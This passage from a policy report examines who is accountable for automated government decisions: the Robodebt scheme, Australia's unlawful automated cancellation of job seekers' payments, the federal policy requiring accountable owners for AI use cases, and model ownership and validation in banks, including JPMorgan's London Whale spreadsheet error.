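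### Shared blame or identifiable decisions

The code of conduct inquiry concluded that "no person is singularly accountable for the design and delivery of the Scheme". The Australian Public Service Commission did not offer this as an excuse, although taken alone it sounds like the Dutch government's appeal to "the collective". The Commission's taskforce criticised very senior officials who had blamed their colleagues, superiors and even junior staff. It rejected heavy workloads as a justification for ignoring legal risks, and insisted that leaders remain accountable for tasks they delegate.

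Several people share the blame for how the scheme began. Ryman misread the law, and Britton approved his paper. Social Services took weeks to obtain a one-sentence opinion and then did not share it. Ministers changed often, and Human Services had four between the launch and the end of 2017. Any of these people could have raised the legal question more forcefully, and none of them intended the result.

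Turnover does not explain what Withnell and Wilson did. Withnell knew about the legal objection and removed the words that had prompted it. Wilson knew about the 2014 advice and let the Ombudsman believe that it no longer applied. Wilson's conduct probably did more harm, because by then the scheme was running at full scale and Holmes considered the Ombudsman's inquiry one of the best chances to end it. Turnover also mattered little at the very top, since Campbell led one department or the other from before the scheme began until well after it stopped.

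A named owner would have helped most in early 2015, when each department could assume that the other had checked whether the scheme was lawful. Someone with a duty to get a written answer would have had to notice that none existed. But by 2017, according to Holmes's findings, Campbell had all the authority an owner would need and used it to avoid learning the answer, so naming her on a register would have achieved little.

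Several of Holmes's recommendations therefore rely on documents more than on individuals. Holmes recommended that every cabinet proposal state whether it needs new legislation and include any legal advice on the point, and that the two departments be required to share legal advice wherever their work overlaps. These rules would have made Withnell's deletions much harder to get away with, because Mason's objection had already led to a written legal opinion. The NACC says the government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

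### The five questions

The two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. Several people, including the departments' secretaries and ministers, were formally responsible because of their posts, but there is no sign that anyone was the named owner of the averaging method.

Warnings reached senior people early. Wilson heard of the legal problem in November 2014 and Withnell in January 2015, and Morrison read in February 2015 that the scheme needed legislation. Campbell received warnings from several sources in 2017, and Leon had received an unfavourable legal opinion by 2019. In the West Coast franchise case, by contrast, nobody senior knew about the main error until the consultants found it.

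Human Services could suspend the scheme, as it did in part in 2017. Ending it was harder because the cabinet had approved it and its savings were in the budget. Even Leon, who ran the department, had to argue with her minister to end it.

The halt came five years after Mason's advice, and the scheme operated for more than four of those years. Even counted from the tribunal's ruling of March 2017, the delay was two years and eight months.

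Four serving officials received penalties, and two retired officials have a public finding of corruption against them. After the warnings of 2017, Campbell ran Social Services until July 2021 and then became head of the foreign affairs department.

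## Automated penalties for Australian job seekers

Between April 2022 and July 2024, the Australian government unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 job seekers. Parliament had changed the law so that officials could choose whether to cancel payments, but a computer system kept cancelling them automatically. Government lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, two months after the Royal Commission reported on Robodebt. The head of the department responsible paused the cancellations about ten months later. The case tests fairly directly whether officials had learned from Robodebt to stop an unlawful system sooner.

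### How demerits lead to penalties

The cancellations came from the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules and software that has penalised job seekers since July 2018 for not doing enough to find work. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the framework, which applied to about 640,000 people a month in late 2024, according to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a review that DEWR commissioned. Most job seekers deal with a private company, known as a provider, which sets tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments.

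A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason receives a demerit. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes what happens as demerits build up:

1. After three demerits, the provider interviews the job seeker to check whether the tasks are suitable.
2. After five, Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services, makes its own assessment. If it decides that the person can manage the tasks, he or she enters the "Penalty Zone".
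3. In the Penalty Zone, the first missed task without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment, and the next costs two weeks'.
4. The third leads to cancellation. The person loses four weeks' payment and has to apply again.

A person leaves the Penalty Zone after three months without missing a task. The framework also suspends payments until people get back in touch, and these suspensions are far more common than penalties. Roughly 195,000 people had a payment suspended in the last three months of 2024.

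People still made some of the decisions. Providers judged whether a job seeker had a valid reason for missing a task, and in the Penalty Zone Services Australia's staff judged whether the excuse was reasonable. But as soon as staff recorded a third failure without a reasonable excuse, the computer cancelled the payment.

### "Must" becomes "may"

Until 8 April 2022, this automation matched the law, under which an official "must" reduce or cancel the payment if there was no reasonable excuse. An amendment then replaced "must" with "may", so officials had to decide whether a penalty was the right response, even without a reasonable excuse. The government gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

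Neither agency changed its software or its procedures. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the computer kept cancelling payments automatically, without staff considering whether to cancel them. A "do not cancel" button would therefore have achieved little unless someone had also told staff they had a choice.

DEWR's policy team wanted the amendment to bring the law closer to existing practice. The team assumed the department's lawyers knew how much of the process was automated. The lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording meant, and nobody considered how it would affect automated cancellations.

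On 23 April 2021, before the bill reached Parliament, Services Australia staff asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After a meeting four days later, DEWR wrote that the bill would support existing processes rather than change them, and that it understood Services Australia had identified no impacts. Services Australia raised no further concerns.

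A mismatch of this kind is hard to spot because the software keeps working as before. DEWR tested new releases against its business rules, so a program that followed the old law would pass. In its quality checks, Services Australia looked for decisions that the law did not support, but it assumed that the automatic step was lawful. In its guide to automated decisions, the Ombudsman tells agencies that modify a system to test it against the legislation. Here the problem arose because nobody had modified the system, so only the continuing monitoring that the Ombudsman also recommends could have caught it.

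As another safeguard, the 2022 law required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on fairness, privacy and transparency for job seekers who use online services. DEWR drafted one but put it aside after the Robodebt Royal Commission to wait for wider government rules on automated decisions, even though the law already required the framework. The Ombudsman sensibly thought the secretary could have issued it and revised it later.

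### One responsible official and two agencies

Unlike in Robodebt, the system had a named owner by post, because the law gave responsibility to the secretary of DEWR. The secretary administers the rules on job seekers' obligations, and the law treats the computer's decisions as the secretary's own. In DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025), Natalie James, who held the post when the lawyers raised their concern, said that she had a duty to act if she reasonably doubted that the framework was lawful, and that she could pause decisions while her department fixed it.

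Most of the work happened outside her department. Providers recorded demerits, and Services Australia assessed job seekers and imposed penalties under powers that the secretary had delegated. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that providers passed on too little information about people's circumstances. Services Australia's staff had to judge job seekers they had never dealt with, so the result depended heavily on how well people could speak up for themselves. Between July and September 2024, when Services Australia found that someone could not meet the requirements, it based the finding on newly disclosed information in 61 per cent of cases.

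First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those whose payments the agencies unlawfully cancelled, but 16 per cent of those using the providers' service. The missing discretion may not have caused this difference, since several earlier decisions determined whether a job seeker could lose a payment.

### From the first concern to the pause

DEWR's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1* (2025), a set of papers released under freedom of information law, includes a chronology of the legal advice. The main steps were:

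- **11 September 2023:** At a meeting about a related matter, the Australian Government Solicitor pointed out that Services Australia's computer might be imposing penalties in a way that did not fit the law.
- **20 October 2023:** After consulting Services Australia, DEWR formally asked the Solicitor for advice, to arrive within two weeks.
- **25 March 2024:** The Solicitor sent a draft, having missed several dates it had given.
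- **27–28 May 2024:** The Solicitor's Chief General Counsel told DEWR that new information made it necessary to reconsider the draft, which was now provisional.
- **1 July 2024:** The Solicitor gave James its likely conclusions in person. Two days later it put them in writing and withdrew the March draft.
- **4 July 2024:** James paused cancellations for persistent failures.

The chronology attributes almost every step before July to an organisation rather than an official. James first appears in June 2024, when the Solicitor asked to postpone a meeting with her, so it is unclear when she first learned of the problem.

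Other pauses followed. In *Secretary’s statement updating on the progress of assurance reviews*, James (2025) said she had ordered some of them and attributed one to the department. Deloitte said a "departmental delegate" had made that one. DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* reports the July 2025 pause but does not identify an official.

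| Date | Penalty paused | Who ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2024 | Cancellation for persistently missing tasks | Secretary |
| 24 September 2024 | Cancellation for not getting back in touch within four weeks | Departmental delegate, post not given |
| 5 March 2025 | Cancellation or a waiting period for losing a job through one's own conduct | Secretary |
| 6 March 2025 | Reductions for persistently missing tasks | Secretary |
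| 5 July 2025 | Penalties for refusing suitable work | DEWR, no official given |

DEWR called the pause on reductions a precaution and said it did not consider past reductions incorrect. That view is hard to reconcile with the 2022 amendment, which gave officials the same choice over reducing a payment as over cancelling it.

A formal power to stop a system is worth much less if the software can keep running. The pause of September 2024 did not fully work. Over the next three months the agencies cancelled another 45 payments, which DEWR blamed on errors in its internal processes. Staff then began checking by hand every day.

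DEWR did not announce the July pause when it took effect. It mentioned the pause in a data release that November, and James explained it to senators the following February. That same month, Services Australia was still warning job seekers that they could lose their payments for missing another task. DEWR told the Ombudsman about the pause on 27 November 2024, almost five months after it began. The Ombudsman thought this was too late, though it was an improvement on 2017, when officials misled his office about Robodebt.

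### The department's explanation

James wrote to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that DEWR had treated the question urgently. The framework involved so many decision points, decision-makers and computer systems that lawyers struggled to work out how it operated. She did not think she had advice based on all the relevant facts until July 2024, when she acted on her lawyers' "strong preliminary views". She regretted that the delay had affected more people.

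The chronology partly supports her, since DEWR asked for advice "as soon as possible" and repeatedly followed up with both the Solicitor and Services Australia. But the complexity is a poor excuse, because DEWR was responsible for the framework and should have known how it cancelled payments.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused cancellations in September 2023, but he considered that it knew enough to do so once it had the March draft advice, and that by continuing it had passed the risk on to job seekers. The Solicitor later withdrew that draft, which James could cite in reply, but nobody told DEWR to treat it as provisional until two months after it arrived. James also ordered the pause more than 11 weeks before the final advice came, so she had not needed certainty to act.

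Waiting to pause cancellations saved very little money. If the agencies cancelled payments at a steady rate, about 360 of the 985 unlawful cancellations (some people lost a payment more than once) came after the Solicitor's first concern, including about 120 after the March draft. DEWR later paid an average of about A$1,445 to each person it compensated. At that average, pausing cancellations in September 2023 would have cost roughly A$500,000.

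### Deloitte's review

In December 2024, DEWR hired Deloitte, which had also worked on the Dutch and Amsterdam models, to check the framework's software against the law and policy. In June 2025, Deloitte reported that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. It found no evidence that developers had ever given officials a way to exercise discretion.

Programmers had often written changes directly into the code instead of updating the rules that the software was designed to apply. This had left thousands of lines of duplicated or conflicting code, and no register showed how the parts fitted together. Any new change was therefore likely to cause further errors.

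Three earlier faults had led to wrongful penalties for 1,326 people. DEWR called them IT defects, but Deloitte concluded that two were flaws in the original design. In those two cases, the code did what its designers had intended in 2018, but they had translated the policy badly, so testing whether the program ran correctly would not have revealed the problem. Staff introduced the third fault while fixing one of the others.

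After DEWR published Deloitte's review in August 2025, the researcher Christopher Rudge found errors in it that he identified as AI "hallucinations". They included references to works that did not exist, as City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* describes. Deloitte admitted using generative AI and agreed to repay the last instalment of its A$439,000 contract, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). In a letter to James, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that its staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

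DEWR released corrected versions on 3 October 2025. It replaced the final report again in February 2026, as DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records.

The false references make the review less trustworthy, but the Ombudsman separately reached its most important finding, that the system left no room for discretion. The criticism of the code depends more on Deloitte, whose reviewers had access to the code. According to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025), the review did not cover Services Australia's systems or decisions made by people, although the Solicitor's original concern was about Services Australia's computer.

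### Compensation and the return of penalties

DEWR reviewed all the unlawful cancellations for persistent failures, but planned to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of about A$873,000. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found DEWR's approach neither fair nor reasonable. People DEWR turned down had to find evidence of their circumstances from up to three years earlier, and its first letter did not tell them when the cancellation happened. Those with further losses, such as the cost of a loan, had to make a separate claim.

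The cancellations for not getting back in touch may have affected many more people. The Ombudsman cited a Guardian report of an analysis that put the number at more than 300,000. DEWR replied that many of them may have lost nothing, because a large majority of people who did not get back in touch reported having a job three months later. That may reduce the compensation due, but it does not make the cancellations lawful, and it does not apply to people who were still out of work.

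In 2026 DEWR began using its own data to identify people who were likely to qualify for compensation, and from October it invited them in batches to claim. Anyone affected by an incorrect cancellation can also claim for financial or other losses without an invitation.

James's successor, Simon Duggan, is bringing the penalties back in stages. DEWR reported that on 26 October 2026 officials resumed suspensions for refusing work and cancellations for not getting back in touch. Those cancellations, the first to return, may have affected more people than any other kind. The Australian Greens' *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026) had objected to the plan in August.

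In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan says cancellations for persistent failures should resume in early 2027, with more human involvement. Shepparton News reported that he told senators the pause was long because computer systems and procedures had to be changed and decision-makers trained. DEWR and Services Australia have also agreed a protocol on who does what when the law changes, which should make it harder for either to assume that the other has checked the software. In late October the Digital Protections Framework was still a draft, four and a half years after Parliament required it.

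### The five questions

The law designated the owner by position, as the secretary of DEWR. No one appears to have had the narrower job of checking that the software still matched the law after the amendment.

In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the change but did not say that the system would be unlawful, so its query was not a clear warning. The Solicitor's concern reached DEWR in September 2023 and James by June 2024.

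James could stop the cancellations, and she did three days after hearing the Solicitor's view. Renée Leon, by contrast, had to argue with her minister to end Robodebt. James's decision was also easier because few people were losing payments each month and the sums were small.

The pause came 297 days after the Solicitor first raised a concern. Robodebt continued for about six times as long after Mason's warning. Officials took longer to deal with one of the earlier software faults. DEWR's IT staff found it in April 2020 but did not fix it until August 2023. They had misjudged it because the government had paused job seekers' obligations during the pandemic.

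The Ombudsman directed most of his findings at the two agencies. *Punishment Pays* (2026), an opinion article in The Point, reports that the employment minister announced on 16 December 2025, a week after the Ombudsman's second report, that James was leaving. The timing alone does not show that James left because of the unlawful cancellations.

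## Accountable use case owners in Australian government

In the job-seeker case, nobody appears to have been responsible for checking that the software still followed the law. The Australian government now has a rule that should help prevent such gaps for AI. Version 2.0 of its Policy for the responsible use of AI in government, which took effect on 15 December 2025, requires agencies to name an accountable use case owner for each significant use of AI and to record that person on an internal register.

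The owner has to assess the use before it starts and monitor it afterwards. But the policy gives owners no express power to stop a system. It also applies only to AI, so it probably doesn't cover a calculation as simple as Robodebt's.

### From one official to an owner for each use

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the government on technology, issued the first version of the policy in 2024. Agencies had 90 days from 1 September that year to nominate accountable officials, according to InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. These officials were responsible for their agency's compliance with the policy, and most agencies needed only one. Under the DTA's *Standard for accountable officials*, the policy did not make them "responsible for the agency's AI use cases". The Tax Office's Chief Data Officer could therefore be its accountable official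 without being responsible for how any of its models behaved.

Version 2.0 keeps the accountable official and adds the owners. A use case is a specific application of AI to a task, so one system can have several. The appendices that begin with the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* bring a use into scope if any of these apply:

- its failure or misuse could cause more than insignificant harm;
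- it will materially influence administrative decisions;
- the public may deal with the AI directly, or feel significant effects from its output, without human review;
- it is designed to use personal, sensitive or security-classified information;
- the DTA has directed that it carries an elevated risk.

The scope is fairly broad. In September 2026, the Department of Social Services disclosed that it was using AI to transcribe scanned and handwritten applications to the National Redress Scheme, which compensates people who were sexually abused as children in institutions. The sensitivity of this information would be enough to bring the use into scope, even though staff check the text against the original. The disclosure appears in *Department of Social Services* on APS AI Tracker, a website that logs changes to agencies' public AI statements and summarises them with an AI model.

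Most departments and agencies have to follow the policy. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025) exempts defence and the intelligence agencies, and only encourages corporate government entities to follow it.

### The deadlines

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* and *AI use case impact assessment*, two parts of the policy, give agencies time to comply:

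| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Adopt a strategic position on AI | 15 June 2026 |
| Name owners and create the register | 15 December 2026 |
| Begin assessing new uses | 15 December 2026 |
| Decide which existing uses are in scope and apply the policy to them | 30 April 2027 |

The extra time for existing uses means that the models an agency has run the longest may be the last to get an owner.

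Results for the June deadline were mixed. Social Services had approved and published a strategy by July. The Australian Federal Police launched its strategy in September, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police*. The aged care regulator had promised to add its strategic position to its public statement by 15 June, but APS AI Tracker's *Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission* first records that update in late September. The police and the regulator may each have had an internal document in time, so these dates do not prove that either missed the deadline.

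In early December 2026, the deadline for owners and registers was still days away, but some agencies had acted early. The companies regulator reported in March that it had a register with designated owners, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*. Social Services, one of the two departments behind Robodebt, described its owners and register in July as "substantially implemented". These are the agencies' own accounts, and outsiders cannot check them against the registers.

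### What an owner has to do

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* gives owners four main duties:

1. Register the use with the agency's accountable official.
2. Assess its likely effects, starting at the design stage. The agency has to finish the assessment and apply any agreed safeguards before it deploys the system.
3. Monitor and evaluate the use regularly.
4. Revalidate the assessment, which means checking and updating it, after a material change in the scope, usage or operation of the use.

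In the assessment, an officer rates the likelihood and consequences of harms such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and poorer access to services. If every risk is low, the agency can end the assessment there and go ahead. If any risk is medium or high, the agency does a fuller assessment of matters such as fairness, reliability and people's ability to challenge a decision.

For a high-risk use, a board or senior executive must oversee the system and receive a review of it at least once a year. The agency must also tell the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), though the notification is "not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case".

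An assessing officer completes each assessment, and an approving officer signs it off. The owner's role is separate, but the Digital Transformation Agency allows the owner to fill one of the other two as well, so an owner could approve the assessment of their own system. This is a weakness for medium-risk uses, because agencies only have to consider whether a board or senior executive should oversee those uses.

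The rules on later changes are better thought out. They cover changes that agencies did not make themselves, including changes in regulation like the one that made the automatic job-seeker cancellations unlawful. But agencies only "should" watch for these changes, whereas they "must" revalidate after a material change to the use itself.

### A register with names that the public cannot see

For each use in scope, the register must include:

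- its name, reference number and description, with the name of any underlying product;
- the type of AI: generative AI, machine learning, natural language processing or computer vision;
- whether the agency is exploring, operating or retiring it;
- the owner's name and email address;
- the criteria that brought it into scope;
- the risk ratings before and after safeguards;
- the date of the latest update to the impact assessment;
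- for high-risk uses, the dates of the last and next reviews.

Agencies also record the area of work, how they use the AI and how far they have applied the government's technical standard. They send the register to the DTA every six months but do not have to publish it. British records, by contrast, give the public an owner's job title but no name.

A name tells colleagues whom to ask, but it goes out of date. APS AI Tracker's *Administrative Review Tribunal* shows that the tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, changed its accountable official from the chief information officer to the chief operating officer and back within about three months. Owners of individual uses may change as often. The required fields do not include the date an owner took over or the previous owner's name. The DTA could partly reconstruct this history by comparing the copies it receives, but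 it might miss someone who held the job for a few months between two copies.

Agencies publish transparency statements that describe their general approach to AI. Some agencies name the accountable official in theirs, as the prime minister's department does in APS AI Tracker's *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet*, but they do not have to name the use case owners. Agencies must also give the public a way to report concerns about AI safety. The policy does not require them to pass those reports to the owner, who could miss the kind of complaints that first exposed the faults in HMRC's Child Benefit scheme.

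The DTA will need staff to make use of the registers it collects. The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026) gives the DTA A$7.7 million over four years, or less than A$2 million a year, for AI governance across the government and a new expert committee. The plan totals A$225.2 million.

### Shared accountability and the power to stop

The Australian standard lets an agency split accountability for a use case between roles and change the arrangement over time. An owner can also delegate tasks to other staff. The DTA recommends that agencies consider sharing accountability with their technology staff. A British SRO, by contrast, cannot share or delegate accountability for a project.

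Agencies have good reason to split responsibility, since the person who understands the policy often does not understand the software. But shared responsibility let each of Robodebt's two departments assume that the other had checked the law. A split is safer if the agency writes down who will check what, but the register has no required field for this.

The standard also does not expressly give owners the power to stop a system, and neither do the policy's rules on incidents. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations* requires "an appropriate governance body or senior executive" to oversee the response to an incident. An owner who is also that executive may be able to suspend the system. Other owners, like the policy owner in the invented council, will have to persuade someone else to do it.

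Under the policy, an event is an AI incident only if it leads to harm or a violation of rights. David Mason's 2014 warning that income averaging was unlawful would not have counted, because the scheme had not started. Agencies can widen the definition, and including early written warnings about legality would be sensible.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) comes closest to dealing with the problem. It suggests that agencies record who has "authority to start, stop, or deactivate the system" and who would stop it in an emergency. But this is optional, and the guidance recommends spreading such roles among several officers where feasible. It also tells agencies to be ready to disengage a system quickly if they find a problem they cannot resolve. Its examples are a data breach, unauthorised access and a compromised system,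 which are all security failures that technology staff already know how to treat as emergencies. Officials have found it much harder to stop a system that was working as designed but might be unlawful.

Agencies can do more than the policy requires. In June 2026 the communications regulator replaced its committee's regular reviews of riskier projects with periodic monitoring and a power to pause or stop systems, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Communications and Media Authority*. Agencies may also add fields to their registers, so any agency could record who can suspend each system.

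### Whether the policy would cover Robodebt

The policy uses the OECD's definition of AI, under which a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Income averaging was a rule that officials chose in advance, so the computer did not infer how to generate its outputs.

An agency could argue that the scheme as a whole inferred debts from tax records. Even then, someone would have to enter it in the register as generative AI, machine learning, natural language processing or computer vision, and it was none of these. Both the scheme and the program that cancelled job seekers' payments would almost certainly have fallen outside the policy.

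The result is lopsided because a program that stops someone's income by applying fixed rules would not need an owner, while Social Services' use of AI to transcribe telephone calls would need one if the calls contain personal information.

If officials had treated Robodebt as AI, the impact assessment would have raised the right issue, legal authority. The guidance warns that an agency generally needs express authority in legislation to automate an administrative decision under an Act, and tells it to get legal advice. But officials should record only the subject of the advice, because the agency could lose its right to keep the advice confidential if they include its content.

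In January 2015, Social Services could therefore have accurately recorded that it had obtained advice on income averaging without disclosing that the advice was unfavourable. The assessment would have helped only if the approving officer had asked to read the advice.

### The promised law on automated decisions

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services. Such a framework could cover fixed rules as well as AI. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024.

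Progress has been slow. The DTA's December 2025 guidance, published two and a half years after the Royal Commission reported, still referred officials to the individual Acts under which they make decisions and to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide. That guide is also the only document on automated decisions in the policy's non-exhaustive list of related frameworks. The Australian Government (2026) addressed automated decisions in a separate part of its response to a Senate inquiry into AI.

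The wait for a general law has also delayed the employment department's digital protections for job seekers. Until there is one, an agency running a system like Robodebt's has to work out its legal position from the relevant Act, and the AI policy does not require the agency to name an owner for the system.

### Copilot and models that suppliers change

It is difficult to assign an owner to a general tool because its uses carry different risks. Staff can use Microsoft Copilot, for example, to summarise a meeting, draft a letter or search a department's files. The policy lets an agency treat the whole product as one use case, with safeguards to match its riskiest application, or treat each use separately with its own owner.

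A single owner can deal with Microsoft and watch for changes to the product, but cannot know what every team does with it. Separate owners for each use are closer to the work, but one of them can hardly switch off a tool that the rest of the department depends on.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI transparency statement* assigns both an accountable owner to each computer system and an executive sponsor to each use of AI. The environment department gives each use an executive sponsor and a business owner, according to its statement in a collection by ANU Cybernetics, a group at the Australian National University. These arrangements at least let one person follow the technology while another follows its effects.

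The Department of Social Services bans AI outside approved uses. The rule is clear but hard to enforce, because staff can type almost anything into a general tool. The department is also testing Copilot Studio, which lets staff build their own AI agents. Agents that do different jobs may each need their own assessment and owner.

The supplier can also change the model after the agency has assessed it. Suppose a complaints team uses a general tool to summarise letters and finishes its assessment in March. In June the supplier installs a new model, which writes more fluently but sometimes leaves out the date by which the complainant needs an answer. The team may not notice the omissions, because it has changed nothing and the summaries look better.

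The policy does not settle whether the owner has to revalidate the assessment when a tool gets a new model. A new model is arguably a material change in how the tool operates, but an agency could decide that the use has not changed. Agencies "should" monitor changes by suppliers and "could" use contracts to obtain information about updates. The register has to include the product's name but does not have to include the model version, so an auditor could not tell from the required details alone whether the assessment covered the model now in use.

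Before buying a system, agencies should find out how the supplier handles new versions, who will monitor and validate the model, and what the agency can do if it malfunctions. A good contract would require notice of major changes and let the agency keep the old version while it tests the new one. A small agency may not have enough bargaining power to get those terms from Microsoft.

The owner can still test the tool without the supplier's help. The DTA recommends setting measurable standards for a system to meet. The complaints team could keep a set of letters with correct summaries and run the letters through the tool every week, which would probably expose the missing dates even if nobody had announced the update. Poole (2026), a deputy head of the DTA, told the chairs of agencies' audit committees in July that with AI "the accountability still sits with us". The owner of a bought model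 therefore has to answer for changes that someone else made.

The supplier may also be another department. According to its statement in the ANU Cybernetics collection, the Department of Finance is developing GovAI Chat, a general AI tool for staff across the government. A use case owner outside Finance might get more notice of changes from Finance than from a private company, but would still depend on Finance to make or reverse them.

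### What auditors have found

In the year to June 2024, 56 federal entities were using AI, but only 36 had policies for governing it and only 15 had policies for checking that it worked properly, according to *AI governance in government*, an article by the law firm Mallesons.

The Australian National Audit Office chose the Tax Office for its first audit of AI governance because the agency both builds its own models and uses public generative AI tools. The auditors found a lack of monitoring of models in use and weaknesses in how the agency managed risk and applied its ethical principles. Global Government Forum's *Australian tax agency to implement audit report’s recommendations on AI governance* (2025) reported that the Tax Office agreed to all seven recommendations, which included aligning the development and deployment of AI with those principles.

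The auditors plan to concentrate on governance while they learn to do more technical audits of AI. Their early work is therefore more likely to show whether a model has an owner than whether the owner has noticed the model's mistakes.

New South Wales is not subject to the federal policy, but auditors examined AI use at ten of its agencies in 2026 and found that all ten kept a register. Only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*, and the rest of their AI use was missing from any inventory. A federal agency could likewise have a named owner for every entry in its register while running other systems that are missing from it.

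## Model owners and senior managers in banks and other companies

By April 2011, eighteen months before the West Coast rail franchise collapsed, American regulators expected banks to give every model an owner and have it checked by people with no stake in it. In British government, by contrast, the owner can come from the team that built the model. Independent checkers at JPMorgan Chase approved a risk model in 2012 with a spreadsheet error that made the bank's trading look safer than it was. Britain has since gone further than America by making senior bankers personally liable for failures in their areas.

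### Owner, validator and auditor

The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, divided the work on a model into ownership, controls and compliance. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict how many mortgage borrowers will default. The owner might be the head of mortgage lending, whose business depends on the predictions. Validators in the risk department test the model and can object to it. Internal auditors later check whether the owner and the validators did what the bank's rules require.

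The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, quoted the guidance at length in its handbook for examiners, *Model Risk Management*. A model's owner had "ultimate accountability for model use and performance" within the bank's policies. The owner had to make sure that staff developed and used the model properly, that it was validated, and that the validators received all the information they needed. The risk department's control staff were to have the authority to restrict a model's use. They could also allow temporary use before validation was complete, but only with safeguards such as a deadline for finishing the validation.

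Regulators called the validators' job "effective challenge" and thought it depended on three things. Validators need a reason to find fault, which is stronger if their pay and promotion do not depend on the model's success. They need enough technical skill to find the faults. They also need enough influence to get them fixed, which comes from formal authority and the support of senior managers.

Thompson wanted an overseer to have both knowledge and independence. Banks split these between two people, an owner who knows the business and a validator who has no stake in the model. This can still fail if the validator backs down in a disagreement. For small banks where one manager runs both development and validation, the OCC suggested sending disagreements to a committee, with that manager normally abstaining from the vote.

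### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed the bank's spare cash. It also traded credit derivatives from London. The value of these contracts depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. One of the office's traders, Bruno Iksil, held positions so large that he became known as the London Whale. The bank lost more than $6.2 billion on those positions in the first nine months of 2012, according to Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan Cuts Dimon Pay 50%, Says CEO Responsible for Lapses*.

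The office measured its risk partly by value at risk (VaR), here the largest daily loss it expected on 95 trading days out of 100. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick 2019) describes how the office exceeded its VaR limit four days in a row that January. It adopted a new VaR model on 30 January, and its reported risk immediately fell by about half.

The traders had a legitimate reason to want a new model, because they thought the old one overstated their risk. But the office built it poorly. One modeller in London did most of the work. He had never developed a VaR model before, and the bank's task force later found that he had asked for more help than he received. He reported to a trader in the business whose risk the model would measure. On 23 January, a week before the new model came into use, this trader emailed him, urging him to keep up the pressure on the staff who had to validate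 it, according to the task force's account quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*.

The model ran on a chain of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy the data from one to the next by hand. ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013) reports that the bank's validators, the Model Review Group, described this process as "error prone" and "not easily scalable". JPMorgan Chase called the group independent in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides for investors. The validators were separate from the traders, but they approved the model without insisting that the office fix the process first.

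The most serious error was in a formula for measuring relative changes in rates, including the hazard rate, an estimate of how likely a borrower is to default. The modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a hazard rate rises from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, dividing the change, 0.2, by the average, 2.1, gives the correct figure of about 9.5 per cent. Dividing by the sum, 4.2, gives about 4.8 per cent.

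The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula halved every change it measured. Markets looked half as volatile as they were, which lowered the VaR. The bank could not say how much of the fall in reported risk on 30 January was due to the error. The new model also differed from the old one in other ways that would have changed the result.

Comparing the two models side by side would have revealed the gap, but not which model was right. Lesley Daniels Webster, a former head of market risk at JPMorgan, said the bank usually ran new models alongside old ones for about three months before relying on them, according to Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012).

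The bank decided to stop using the model in the spring, while preparing its first-quarter accounts, and found the worst error only afterwards. According to the task force's report, as quoted by the podcast Dear Analyst, staff discovered further mistakes after that decision. On 10 May the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, disclosed the losses and the return to the old model. The bank revised the office's average VaR for the quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

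Traders, not the faulty model, made the losing trades, and a correct model might not have prevented them. Metrick notes that Iksil, his colleagues and their managers disregarded several other risk measures and limits that quarter. Ina Drew, the head of the Chief Investment Office, ordered them to stop trading the portfolio on 23 March, after learning that they had broken a limit unrelated to VaR.

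VaR was a harder warning to ignore, though, because it reached the bank's most senior managers. The US Senate's inquiry found that the January breach had also pushed the whole bank over its limit, and that Dimon had approved a temporary increase. After the new model halved the office's VaR, the bank no longer needed to ask him for a higher limit.

### The American guidance of 2026

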